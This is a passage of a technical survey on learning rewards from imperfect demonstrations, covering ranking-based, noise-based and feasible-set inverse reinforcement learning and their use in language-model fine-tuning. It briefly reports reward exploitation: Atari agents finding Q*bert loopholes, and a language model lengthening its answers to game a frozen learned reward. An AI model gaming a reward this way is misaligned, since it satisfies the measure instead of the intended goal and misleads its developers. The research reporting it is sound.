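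This removes the link between reward and frequency. The driver who wants fast roads but wrongly believes they are jammed takes C on six trips, B on three and A on one. Maximum entropy matches the average count of 0.5 with a weight of −0.83. If someone instead ranks the same ten trips by how well they turned out, with A first and C last, every comparison pushes the weight up, even though the driver took A only once.

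The size of the weight θ remains uncertain. If all the comparisons are correct, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so only a penalty or stopping early keeps θ finite. If the person ranking the trips sometimes prefers the worse one, θ stays finite and its size reflects that person's consistency, just as βθ reflected the driver's. The learned reward can also still contain potential shaping. If all the trips start in one town and end in the other, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every trip of the same length, so it does not affect their order.

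T-REX gets more training data from a short list of ranked trajectories by comparing fragments of them, giving each fragment the rank of its source. Some of these ranks are wrong, since a poor trajectory can contain a good stretch. In most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also chose fragments so that the one from the better trajectory never started earlier than the other. This encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on.

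The Atari demonstrations came from 12 stages of a reinforcement learning agent's training, and the researchers ranked the demonstrations by true score. The learner saw the screen with the score hidden. The table compares T-REX with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trained on ten demonstrations from the best of these stages.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Adversarial imitation |
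|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored zero in the other, Hero. However, each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, judged by the true reward, which a user would not have. The Q\*bert score is misleading as evidence about the learned reward, which predicted true scores poorly in that game. The agent did well because it found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for making an enemy jump off the edge.

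T-REX tolerated some errors in the ranking. On Hopper, it performed fairly well until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. For Atari, people paid through a crowdsourcing site watched pairs of videos and chose the better one. Their majority choices were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ranking the simulated-robot demonstrations by when they occurred in training, with later ones assumed to be better, worked about as well as true rankings in most cases.

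Most of these demonstrations came from a program that steadily improved as it learned. When T-REX was given correctly ranked demonstrations from human beginners, it clearly beat the best human demonstration in three of five games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

### Making a ranking with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

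1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run this policy with different amounts of noise, replacing each action by a random one with probability ε.
3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy ones first.
4. Fit a reward to the ranking with the T-REX loss and train a new policy on it.

In the three-route example, a copy of the demonstrator averages 1.5 fast stretches per trip, and noise lowers this average to 1.5 − 0.5ε. Trips with less noise contain more fast stretches, so the weight is positive.

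Brown and colleagues describe relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case of this approach, with a single noise level and a linear reward. The connection is close. Suppose demonstrations follow P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))/Z, where Q is the distribution of the noisy trajectories, and draw one trajectory from each. The probability that the demonstration is τ₂ and the noisy trajectory is τ₁, divided by the probability of the reverse, is

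P(τ₂)Q(τ₁) / (P(τ₁)Q(τ₂)) = exp(θ·f(τ₂) − θ·f(τ₁)),

because Z and the baseline probabilities cancel. These are exactly the odds in the T-REX loss, so with plenty of data the ranking method and the relative entropy method find the same θ. For the three routes, where the demonstrator follows the formula only approximately, comparing its trips with uniformly random ones gives a weight of 0.86 instead of 0.83.

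An automatic ranking therefore adds only the assumption that noise makes the demonstrator worse, and no new evidence about what the demonstrator wants. If a driver avoids fast roads because of a false belief, noise raises the average count from 0.5 towards 1, and D-REX ranks the noisier, better trips as worse. A human judge could correct the driver's mistake, but the automatic ranking repeats it. *Imitating the Imperfect* also questions the assumption that performance falls steadily as noise increases, which may not hold in complex tasks.

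D-REX can work well when mistakes are mostly random. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, again counting the best of three runs, it beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the return rose from 187.7 to 972.9. The result for Hopper was less reliable, with a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574, and adversarial imitation did better there with 2,700. On Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. To check whether D-REX had merely learned to reward survival, the researchers also tested an agent that received one point per time step, and it did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

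The paper gives a condition under which a learned reward must lead to a better policy than the demonstrator's. Let e be the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and let c be the largest difference in any feature count between the optimal policy and the learner's. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the learner beats the demonstrator whenever

demonstrator's suboptimality gap > c + 2e/(1 − γ).

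The return of each of the two policies under the learned reward is off by at most e/(1 − γ), and these two returns differ by at most c. The learner's true return therefore falls short of the best possible return by at most the right-hand side. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 2, so the condition holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than 2. Because the theorem takes the error as given, a poor demonstrator seems easier to beat, but it may also lead to a worse learned reward. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

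A ranking also doesn't show how much performance changes between noise levels. If a task needs 20 correct actions in a row and any random action ruins it, 5 percent noise cuts the success rate from 100 to 36 percent, while raising the noise from 50 to 55 percent makes almost no difference. The ranking treats both increases the same. Self-supervised reward regression, which Chen, Paleja and Gombolay introduced in 2021, models how performance falls with noise instead of using only the order.

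### Putting several kinds of feedback into one loss

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combined rankings, failures and ordinary demonstrations in a method called LEOPARD. It turns every piece of feedback into a partial ordering, which says that some trajectories are better than others but may leave some pairs unordered. Each trajectory τ then contributes the probability of choosing it from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it:

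exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))), summed over the trajectories τ′ ranked below τ.

The loss is the sum of −ln of these probabilities, plus a penalty that keeps the reward smooth along trajectories. For a preference between two trajectories, the probability is given by the T-REX formula. Successful demonstrations rank above all of the learner's own trajectories, and failed ones rank below them. For a successful demonstration, the denominator resembles the maximum entropy Z estimated from the learner's trajectories, but without importance weights.

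If the total loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the reward orders every pair of trajectories as the feedback does. When the reward gives the higher-ranked trajectory a return no greater than the other's, the probability of the correct order is at most one half, so that pair alone adds at least ln 2 to the loss.

But the feedback itself may be wrong. Ranking successful demonstrations above the learner's current and future behaviour assumes that the learner never does better than the demonstrator. If the demonstration is a trip by B and the learner has found A, the loss pushes the reward for B above the reward for A. Adversarial training has the same problem when the learner's samples are good. LEOPARD ranks the agent's trajectories above failed demonstrations, which can also be a mistake. In one environment, where the agent has to avoid falling off a cliff, its trajectories could easily be as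 bad as the failures, so the researchers stopped using that ranking there.

LEOPARD clearly outperformed the standard approach, which learns from demonstrations first and then adjusts the reward to fit preferences. Combining several types of feedback was often better than using one. But all the feedback was artificial. The preferences followed the assumed exponential rule, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. The tests show that the loss uses correct feedback efficiently, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works with feedback from people whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

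### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the demonstrations are unranked but the learner knows who produced each one, it can try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from their behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (IRLEED) gives each demonstrator i a deviation ε_i and an inverse temperature β_i. Demonstrator i perceives the reward as (θ + ε_i)·f, where the shared weights θ define the true reward. IRLEED chooses θ and every ε_i and β_i to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations.

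Let f_i be demonstrator i's average feature counts and m_i the counts that the model expects from that demonstrator. The slopes of the log-likelihood are

- for ε_i: β_i(f_i − m_i);
- for θ: Σ β_i(f_i − m_i), summed over the demonstrators;
- for β_i: (θ + ε_i)·(f_i − m_i).

Precise demonstrators have more influence on θ because their β_i is larger. If the model's behavior scores higher than the demonstrator's under the perceived reward, β_i falls, which makes the model's choices more random.

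The slope for θ is the sum of the slopes for the ε_i, so once every ε_i fits its demonstrator, the slope for θ is zero whatever value θ has. Suppose that, with every β_i fixed at 1, two drivers have fitted weights of 0.83 and a third has −0.83. A shared weight of 0 fits them perfectly with deviations of 0.83, 0.83 and −0.83, but so does a shared weight of 5 with different deviations. The paper therefore gives no guarantee of recovering the true reward, and its practical version penalises the squares of the deviations. With a small penalty, the shared weight in this example would be the average, about 0.28, which has the same sign as the majority of the drivers' weights.

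This works if the demonstrators' errors tend to cancel. If two of the three drivers wrongly believed that fast roads were jammed, the shared weight would be −0.28, and the method would treat the driver with the right belief as the least accurate. Errors were likely to cancel in the simulated tests because each demonstrator's error was random and independent of the others'.

In the gridworld test, IRLEED improved on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning by 30.3 percent on average, and it helped most when demonstrators were precise but had inaccurate rewards. For two control tasks, the table compares IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning, the method that IRLEED extended in these tests. Returns are shown as multiples of the best demonstrator's return.

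| Demonstrators | Task | Inverse soft-Q learning | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise and inaccurate | Cartpole | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Imprecise and inaccurate | Lunar Lander | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Precise but inaccurate | Cartpole | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Precise but inaccurate | Lunar Lander | 0.94 | 1.30 |

One experiment combined demonstrations from a trained agent with recordings of skilled human players. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score in Space Invaders from 768 to 910, while inverse soft-Q learning's score stayed at about 755. The recordings came from web browsers, and their colours and frame rates differed from the simulator's. IRLEED's extra parameters may therefore have helped by absorbing these differences rather than by measuring the players' skill.

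The paper also argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can do no better than the average demonstrator. That limit applies to the soft-optimal policy, but not to a planner that maximises the fitted reward.

### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces estimates of skill with a stated upper limit ε_k on each demonstrator k's suboptimality gap under the true reward. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. Poiani and colleagues had used such limits alongside an optimal demonstrator, but here every demonstrator may be imperfect.

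Let d(s,a) be the fraction of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. These fractions add up to 1. Multiplying each by its reward and adding up the results gives r·d, which is the policy's return times 1 − γ. The constraint for demonstrator k is

r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k, for every possible policy's d.

Each of these inequalities is linear in the reward. By a standard result about linear programs, the learner can replace the long list of policies with one unknown value per state and solve the problem by linear programming. Without a fixed scale, shrinking the reward would satisfy any limit, so the method requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions.

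For example, suppose one driver splits trips evenly between A and B, another splits them evenly between A and C, and each has a declared limit of 0.5. The first driver's limit allows a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others, because that driver would earn 0.5 out of a possible 1. The second driver would earn nothing, which breaks the second limit. With both limits, B's reward can exceed A's by at most two-thirds. The set of rewards that satisfies both limits is smaller than the set that satisfies either one, even though neither driver is optimal.

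The method makes no assumption about how mistakes happen, so it does not infer a preference just because a habit is frequent. But it relies on the limits being correct. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the usual demonstrator, with proportions of 60, 30 and 10 percent, has a gap of 0.17. A limit of 1 excludes no rewards, while a limit of 0.1 excludes the true one. Among the rewards that remain under the limit of 0.1 and give C zero, A can be at most 0.14 better than B, when the true difference is 0.33.

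When the gaps are unknown, the paper suggests tuning the limits, starting loose and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on separate data. This requires another measure of good performance, which the designer often lacks.

### What the intersection can recover

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of feasible rewards. The shrinkage theorem says when the set must become strictly smaller. Let N be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the fraction of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. If all the declared limits are correct, the set shrinks without losing any true reward whenever

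new demonstrator's limit < α/N.

The proof uses a reward of 1/N for every pair already visited and 0 elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it belongs to the old set, but the new demonstrator has a gap of α/N. If the new limit is smaller than α/N, the reward is not in the new set.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the second of the two drivers above, α/N is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is below the limit of 0.5, yet the set shrank. The set shrinks exactly when some reward in the old set gives the new demonstrator a gap above that demonstrator's limit. The difference matters in large problems because, with a limit of 0.1, the simpler condition can hold only if earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten state-action pairs.

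Shrinking the set of rewards is not enough if the wrong ones remain. The paper measures this mismatch as the most that the truly optimal policy falls short of optimal under any reward left in the set. If the mismatch is zero, the truly optimal policy is also optimal under every remaining reward. Two theorems bound the mismatch, and both assume that the declared limits are correct.

The first applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Let d be the average of their time fractions, ε the same average of their limits and d\* the optimal policy's fractions. Then

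mismatch ≤ Σ|d(s,a) − d\*(s,a)| + ε.

For a driver who takes A on 95 percent of trips and B on the rest, with a limit of 0.05, the bound is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, while the actual mismatch is about 0.05. For the two drivers who take A on half their trips, the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because the mismatch cannot exceed 1.

The second theorem does not need a nearly optimal demonstrator. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which the optimal policy has a gap of more than δ. The theorem requires a reference reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and a demonstrator k that meet two conditions. The demonstrator's gap under r′ must be within δ of its limit ε_k without exceeding it, and the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator must be larger under r̃ than under r′. Demonstrator k's gap under r̃ is then

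(optimal policy's gap under r̃) + (increase in its lead) + (demonstrator k's gap under r′) > δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k.

The demonstrator exceeds its limit under r̃, so r̃ is excluded from the set. If every such r̃ is excluded this way, the mismatch is at most δ. Under a slightly stricter version of this condition, a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

The theorem requires more than a demonstration of each correct action. Suppose a trip has two junctions, each with a shortcut and a long way, and the true reward is 0.5 for a shortcut and 0 for a long way. One driver knows only the first shortcut and another knows only the second. Each averages 0.25 per junction when the best possible average is 0.5, so both have a gap of 0.25. If the reward is reversed, so that each long way earns 0.5 and each shortcut earns 0, both drivers still average 0.25 and stay within their limits, but a driver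 who takes both shortcuts earns nothing. The reversed reward therefore remains in the set, even though the data include every correct choice. The theorem does not apply because the optimal driver's lead over each of the others is smaller under the reversed reward, not larger.

### The case against maximum entropy and rankings

The paper also proves that maximum entropy and ranking methods can still have a large error on data where the paper's first bound is as small as desired. In the maximum entropy example, one good demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions, and many bad demonstrators always take the worse one. The limit for the bad demonstrators is 1, so they do not constrain the feasible set. But the maximum entropy learner uses a fixed positive inverse temperature for each demonstrator, so enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. With β = 1 for everyone,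 two bad demonstrators are enough to reverse the sign of the reward.

This is a weakness of fitting frequencies. However, the feasible-set method succeeds here because it is given the identity of the good demonstrator. The proof does not cover a maximum entropy method that can exclude the bad demonstrators by setting their β to zero, or one that estimates each β from the data.

The ranking example has a good demonstrator, two middling ones and a bad one. The training comparisons rank each of the first three above the bad one, but they don't rank the good one above the middling ones. Because there are two middling demonstrators, the learner gives all the reward to the action they usually take. If the two missing comparisons were added, the same loss would lead it to give all the reward to the right action, provided the middling demonstrators take that action rarely enough. T-REX normally trains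 on all the ranked pairs, so the example shows the danger of an incomplete ranking more than a flaw in learning from a complete one.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Even correct limits leave some useless rewards in the set, such as a constant reward, which satisfies any limits because it makes every policy optimal. The method therefore selects the feasible reward with the largest difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that the designer believes to be much worse. As in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the choice of baseline. A known difference in performance between two demonstrators can also be added as a linear constraint, which would exclude the constant reward directly.

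The first experiment used a 20×20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each moved the agent from one square to another. The optimal policy used every portal correctly. Demonstrators ignored the portals they did not know and otherwise took the best route. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each knew a different single portal. The table shows the optimal policy's gap under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

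| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different single portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different single portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most striking because none of those demonstrators knew more than one portal, yet the feasible-set method combined their knowledge. Maximum entropy barely improved. A good final result is less surprising in the first version, because the twentieth demonstrator was optimal.

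Three features of the test limit what it shows about maximum entropy. Every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1 and the same fixed inverse temperature β of 1, even when their skill ranged from one portal to 20. The maximum entropy rewards also had to add up to 1. With five actions, choosing at random earns an entropy bonus of ln 5, or about 1.61, per step, while no single step can earn a reward above 1. The model therefore predicts much more random movement than these demonstrators showed, and a larger β might have fitted them better. Finally, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 in this table. The selection rule steers the feasible-set method away from constant rewards, but the true return of a planner that uses the learned reward would have been a more convincing measure.

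The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, as the reward model. Each task was an arithmetic question requiring one to five chained calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five artificial demonstrators could name only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool name. Under the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with five, averaging 70.2 percent. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

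The paper attributes the low score to fitting data from only suboptimal demonstrators. That would explain a preference for "unknown", but the wrong answers in the test contained the name of another tool. When a step requires addition, one demonstrator writes "add", four write "unknown" and none writes "multiply", so a reward that fits the data should still be higher for "add" than for "multiply". The result may therefore be partly due to how the researchers trained the maximum entropy model.

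The feasible-set method also had a baseline answer to each question, with "unknown" in place of every tool name. At the addition step, the demonstrators chose "add" 20 percent of the time and "unknown" 80 percent of the time, while the baseline always used "unknown". Subtracting the baseline's frequencies from the demonstrators' gives +0.2 for "add" and −0.2 for "unknown", which favors the correct tool before the learner applies any limit on skill. A relative entropy learner could have used the same baseline, but the experiment did not include such a learner.

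## Language models trained on imperfect demonstrations

The same methods apply to language models, which learn partly from written demonstrations. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to predict the tokens of answers written by people or other models.

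The people who write a language model's training text make mistakes too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### The penalty for leaving a reference model

After fine-tuning, many developers train the model further by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on human judgments. The reward is accurate only for text similar to what the judges saw, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a baseline, the reference model, which is usually the fine-tuned model itself. For a prompt x and possible answers y, training maximises

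Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − λ Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The second sum is the relative entropy of the trained model π from the reference π_ref, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (Papers on language models usually write β for this weight, which is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature.) The best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms, solve for r and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes λ ln Z(x) minus λ times the relative entropy of π from π\*, which is largest when π = π\*.

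This is the formula that Boularias and colleagues derived for trajectories, with the reference model here serving as Q. They inferred the reward from demonstrations, whereas here the developer supplies it. The formula's problem with gambles doesn't arise here, because adding a token to a text always has the same result.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time and repeats a misconception 20 percent of the time. With a penalty weight of λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, training raises the share of correct answers to 92 percent. Halving λ raises it to 97 percent.

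### Reading a reward off two models

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around:

r(x,y) = λ ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x).

Anyone who can compute the probabilities of both models can therefore calculate the reward, apart from the last term. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.14 for the correct answer and −0.86 for the wrong one. These values differ by 1, as the original rewards of 1 and 0 do, but the original rewards cannot be recovered without the last term.

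Because the missing term depends only on the prompt, we can use the two models to tell which of two answers to the same question has the higher reward, but not to compare the rewards of answers to different questions. As in the earlier examples, the scale of the reward is unknown without λ, and potential shaping can move reward from one token to another within an answer.

Direct preference optimization uses this relationship to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It substitutes the formula for r into the exponential rule that T-REX uses for pairs of trajectories. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss depends only on the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the answers.

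### Why a flexible reward copies the writers

When a developer's only data are written demonstrations, inferring a reward from them may offer no more than copying them. According to the equivalence theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, min-max inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood agree on any dataset when transitions are deterministic. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) reached a related result for language models in *Inverse-RLignment*, showing that minimising the relative entropy of the demonstrators' answers from the model's gives exactly the objective of supervised fine-tuning.

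If the reward can be any function of the text, every policy π is soft-optimal for some reward, such as λ ln π for each token. Searching over all rewards is then the same as searching over all policies, and the policy with the highest likelihood reproduces the writers' frequencies. Inverse reinforcement learning with a fully flexible reward is therefore supervised fine-tuning. If half the writers repeat a misconception, the model will repeat it in half of its answers.

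Always choosing the most probable answer would remove rare slips but cannot correct an error that most writers share, and a model trained by simple copying can also choose answers this way. To do better than copying, a method has to restrict the reward, contrast the demonstrations with the model's own answers, or use information about quality.

Contrasting demonstrations with a model's own answers is, by itself, a weaker source of improvement than it looks. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derived a gradient for inverse reinforcement learning that raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers the probability of answers sampled from the current model. But the average of ∇ ln π over a model's own answers is always zero, because Σ π ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π and the probabilities always add up to 1. The term for sampled answers therefore vanishes on average, leaving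 the gradient of supervised fine-tuning.

Their practical algorithm does differ from fine-tuning. It samples answers from an earlier version of the model and passes the difference between the two log-ratios through a logistic function, as direct preference optimization does. In effect, it ranks each demonstration above the model's own answer. This can help when data are limited, but like LEOPARD, it assumes the writer did better than the model.

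### Restricting the reward

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of restricting rewards with three possible answers, a uniform reference model, and a single demonstration of the third answer. Fine-tuning gives that answer a probability of 100 percent. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, its probability is at most exp(R/λ)/(2 + exp(R/λ)), or about 79 percent when R is twice λ. If the demonstration was a mistake, the restricted learner still gives the other two answers some probability.

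Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a softer restriction. For each demonstrated token, their loss is

−ln π(a|s) + c (ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))².

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy and the value function V imply, so the second term penalises large rewards. Setting c to zero gives supervised fine-tuning.

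The experiments used T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on tasks that included summarising texts, solving school mathematics problems and translating from English to German. The method slightly improved performance and produced more varied answers. On the smallest subsets of a news-summary dataset, ordinary fine-tuning got worse as training continued, while the penalised version did not. This suggests that the penalty reduces overfitting to a small sample, but an error shared by most of the writers would remain even in a large sample.

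Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked the quality of the answers, using a version that mixed in some of the model's own samples, which they found important for consistent results. The rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard score for summaries, 0.43 with one for translations, and 0.17 with accuracy in mathematics. For ordinary fine-tuning, all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The summary and translation scores measure overlap with reference texts, so they partly reward resemblance to the demonstrators. Mathematical accuracy, which had the weakest correlation, doesn't depend on how the demonstrators write. The researchers explain the weak correlation by the fact that accuracy depends only on the final number, which makes it harder to learn from whole answers.

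### Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers

Li and colleagues tested their contrast method on Zephyr, an already fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Using 50,000 demonstrated conversations, they raised its average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. Its truthfulness score rose from 34.07 to 36.84, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 58.86 to 57.72. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the best average was 37.69, compared with 37.27 both before training and after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues describe the approach in their abstract as robust to low-quality data, but they did not vary the quality of the demonstrations in these experiments.

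Sun and van der Schaar pointed out that if GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a smaller model writes the other answers, a discriminator trained to tell them apart may learn to recognise GPT-4's choice of verbs or formatting instead of what makes an answer good. They therefore used answers from the fine-tuned model as positive examples and answers from the same model before fine-tuning as negative ones. An ideal discriminator trained on these two sets recovers ln(π_fine-tuned/π_initial), which is the reward Rafailov and colleagues' formula gives for the two models when λ = 1.

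They used this reward to pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 compared the selected answers with ordinary ones. On a harmlessness task with GPT-2, the selected answers won 67.7 percent of comparisons and lost 17.6 percent. On a helpfulness task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, they won 93.2 percent and lost 2.9 percent. A reward trained on human preferences did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. Because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, the selected answers may have won partly by resembling its style.

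*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) combined a contrast with a much stricter limit on the reward. The discriminator uses only eight features of an answer: length, several measures of topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a larger language model. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The table shows how often another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the trained Qwen2.5-3B better than the original, excluding ties.

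| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization with demonstrations as preferred answers | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the average of the two quality scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward, updated during training | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward, frozen | 58.1% |

The frozen reward failed because it favoured long answers. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the real ones. Updating the reward against recent answers kept the average near 648 tokens. When the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen reward reached 83.7 percent and the updated one 84.6 percent. A restricted reward is therefore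 not safe by itself, because the model can exploit any feature the reward includes.

The two quality scores also add information that the demonstrations don't contain. For Qwen, learning how to weight the features worked better than maximising the scores directly. For Gemma 3-4B, maximising the scores directly worked better, at 75.9 percent compared with 61.8 percent for the inferred reward. The demonstrations in both tests came from a much stronger model, so the results concern getting more out of good demonstrations, not correcting bad ones.

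### Judgments of quality

Training on human comparisons can make a model outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Further fine-tuning on only the preferred summary from each compared pair did not significantly improve it. Training on the comparisons with direct preference optimization produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time. In a separate check, people agreed with GPT-4's choices about as often as they agreed with one another.

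The tool-use experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also relied on outside information, in the form of declared limits on skill.

### Rewards recovered from trained models

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extract a reward from the fine-tuning process itself. They save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and give each token the reward

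ln π_final(a|s) − ln π_half(a|s).

The final model's log-probability is never positive, so if it were used alone, each extra token would lower the total and the model would learn to stop early. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probability largely removes this bias.

In one example, the question was how much a worker earns for 45 hours at $10 an hour, with hours after the first 40 paid at 1.2 times the usual rate. The researchers altered a correct answer to use an overtime multiplier of 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. This suggests that fine-tuning had taught the model something about which steps were right, though it is only one example.

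They then trained the final model further on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as in fine-tuning. They report consistent improvements over the fine-tuned models for four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The improvement does not come from new evidence about quality, since the reward is derived entirely from two stages of copying. The method pushes the model further in the direction it moved during the second half of fine-tuning. This helps if the later changes were improvements, but it would strengthen the writers' misconceptions if the model was picking those up by then.

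The paper also gives a condition for safe improvement. If the return under the recovered reward rises by m, the true return rises by at least m − 2He, where H is the number of tokens and e is the largest error in any token's reward. For an answer of 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, m must exceed 4 before the bound guarantees any improvement. The derivation assumes the demonstrations are optimal for the true reward, so it does not cover writers who share a mistake.

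According to Wiliński and colleagues, Joselowitz and others tried in 2024 to recover the reward behind models that had already learned from human feedback. They used a maximum margin method that scored the models' internal activations, and then fine-tuned other models with the recovered rewards. An observer without the reference model, the baseline here, cannot separate what the feedback rewarded from what the model already tended to write.

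### When the reference model is better than the demonstrations

Suppose again that the reference model answers correctly 80 percent of the time, but only half of the demonstrations are correct. The reward inferred from these demonstrations is higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one by λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ. A skilled baseline causes the same reversal in the three-route example.

A stronger penalty for leaving the reference model does not prevent this. If λ doubles, the fitted reward also doubles, and the model is still correct only half the time. The penalty is a safeguard when the reward comes from somewhere else, but here the learner adjusts the reward until the model matches the demonstrations. Using the inferred reward with half the original penalty lowers the share of correct answers further, to 20 percent.

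Limiting the size of the reward helps. If the rewards for the two answers can differ by at most 0.5λ, the model remains correct 71 percent of the time. But the same limit reduces how much the model learns from good demonstrations. A reference model that was correct 20 percent of the time would improve to 29 percent, instead of reaching the demonstrators' 50 percent.

A developer could also use one model to infer the reward and another as the starting point for training. Suppose a weaker model is correct 20 percent of the time. The demonstrators give the correct answer more often than that model does, so the inferred reward is higher for the correct answer by 1.39λ. Training the stronger model with this reward would raise its share of correct answers from 80 to 94 percent. This works only if the weaker model makes the mistake more often than the demonstrators do. If it had never learned the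 misconception, the inferred reward would again be higher for the wrong answer.

The experiments offer only indirect evidence about models that are already better than their demonstrations. On Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness task, the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored higher than the GPT-4 demonstrations on an automatic measure, and selecting answers with a reward based on the weaker initial model still improved it. However, GPT-4 had refused to answer some of the test prompts, which may have lowered its score. Zephyr is another possible example. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues notes that further ordinary fine-tuning would only harm it, yet the contrast method raised its average score. This shows that the method can get more from the data than copying does, but not that Zephyr was better than the people or models that wrote the demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues avoided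 the problem by using only pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that the models could still learn from the demonstrations.
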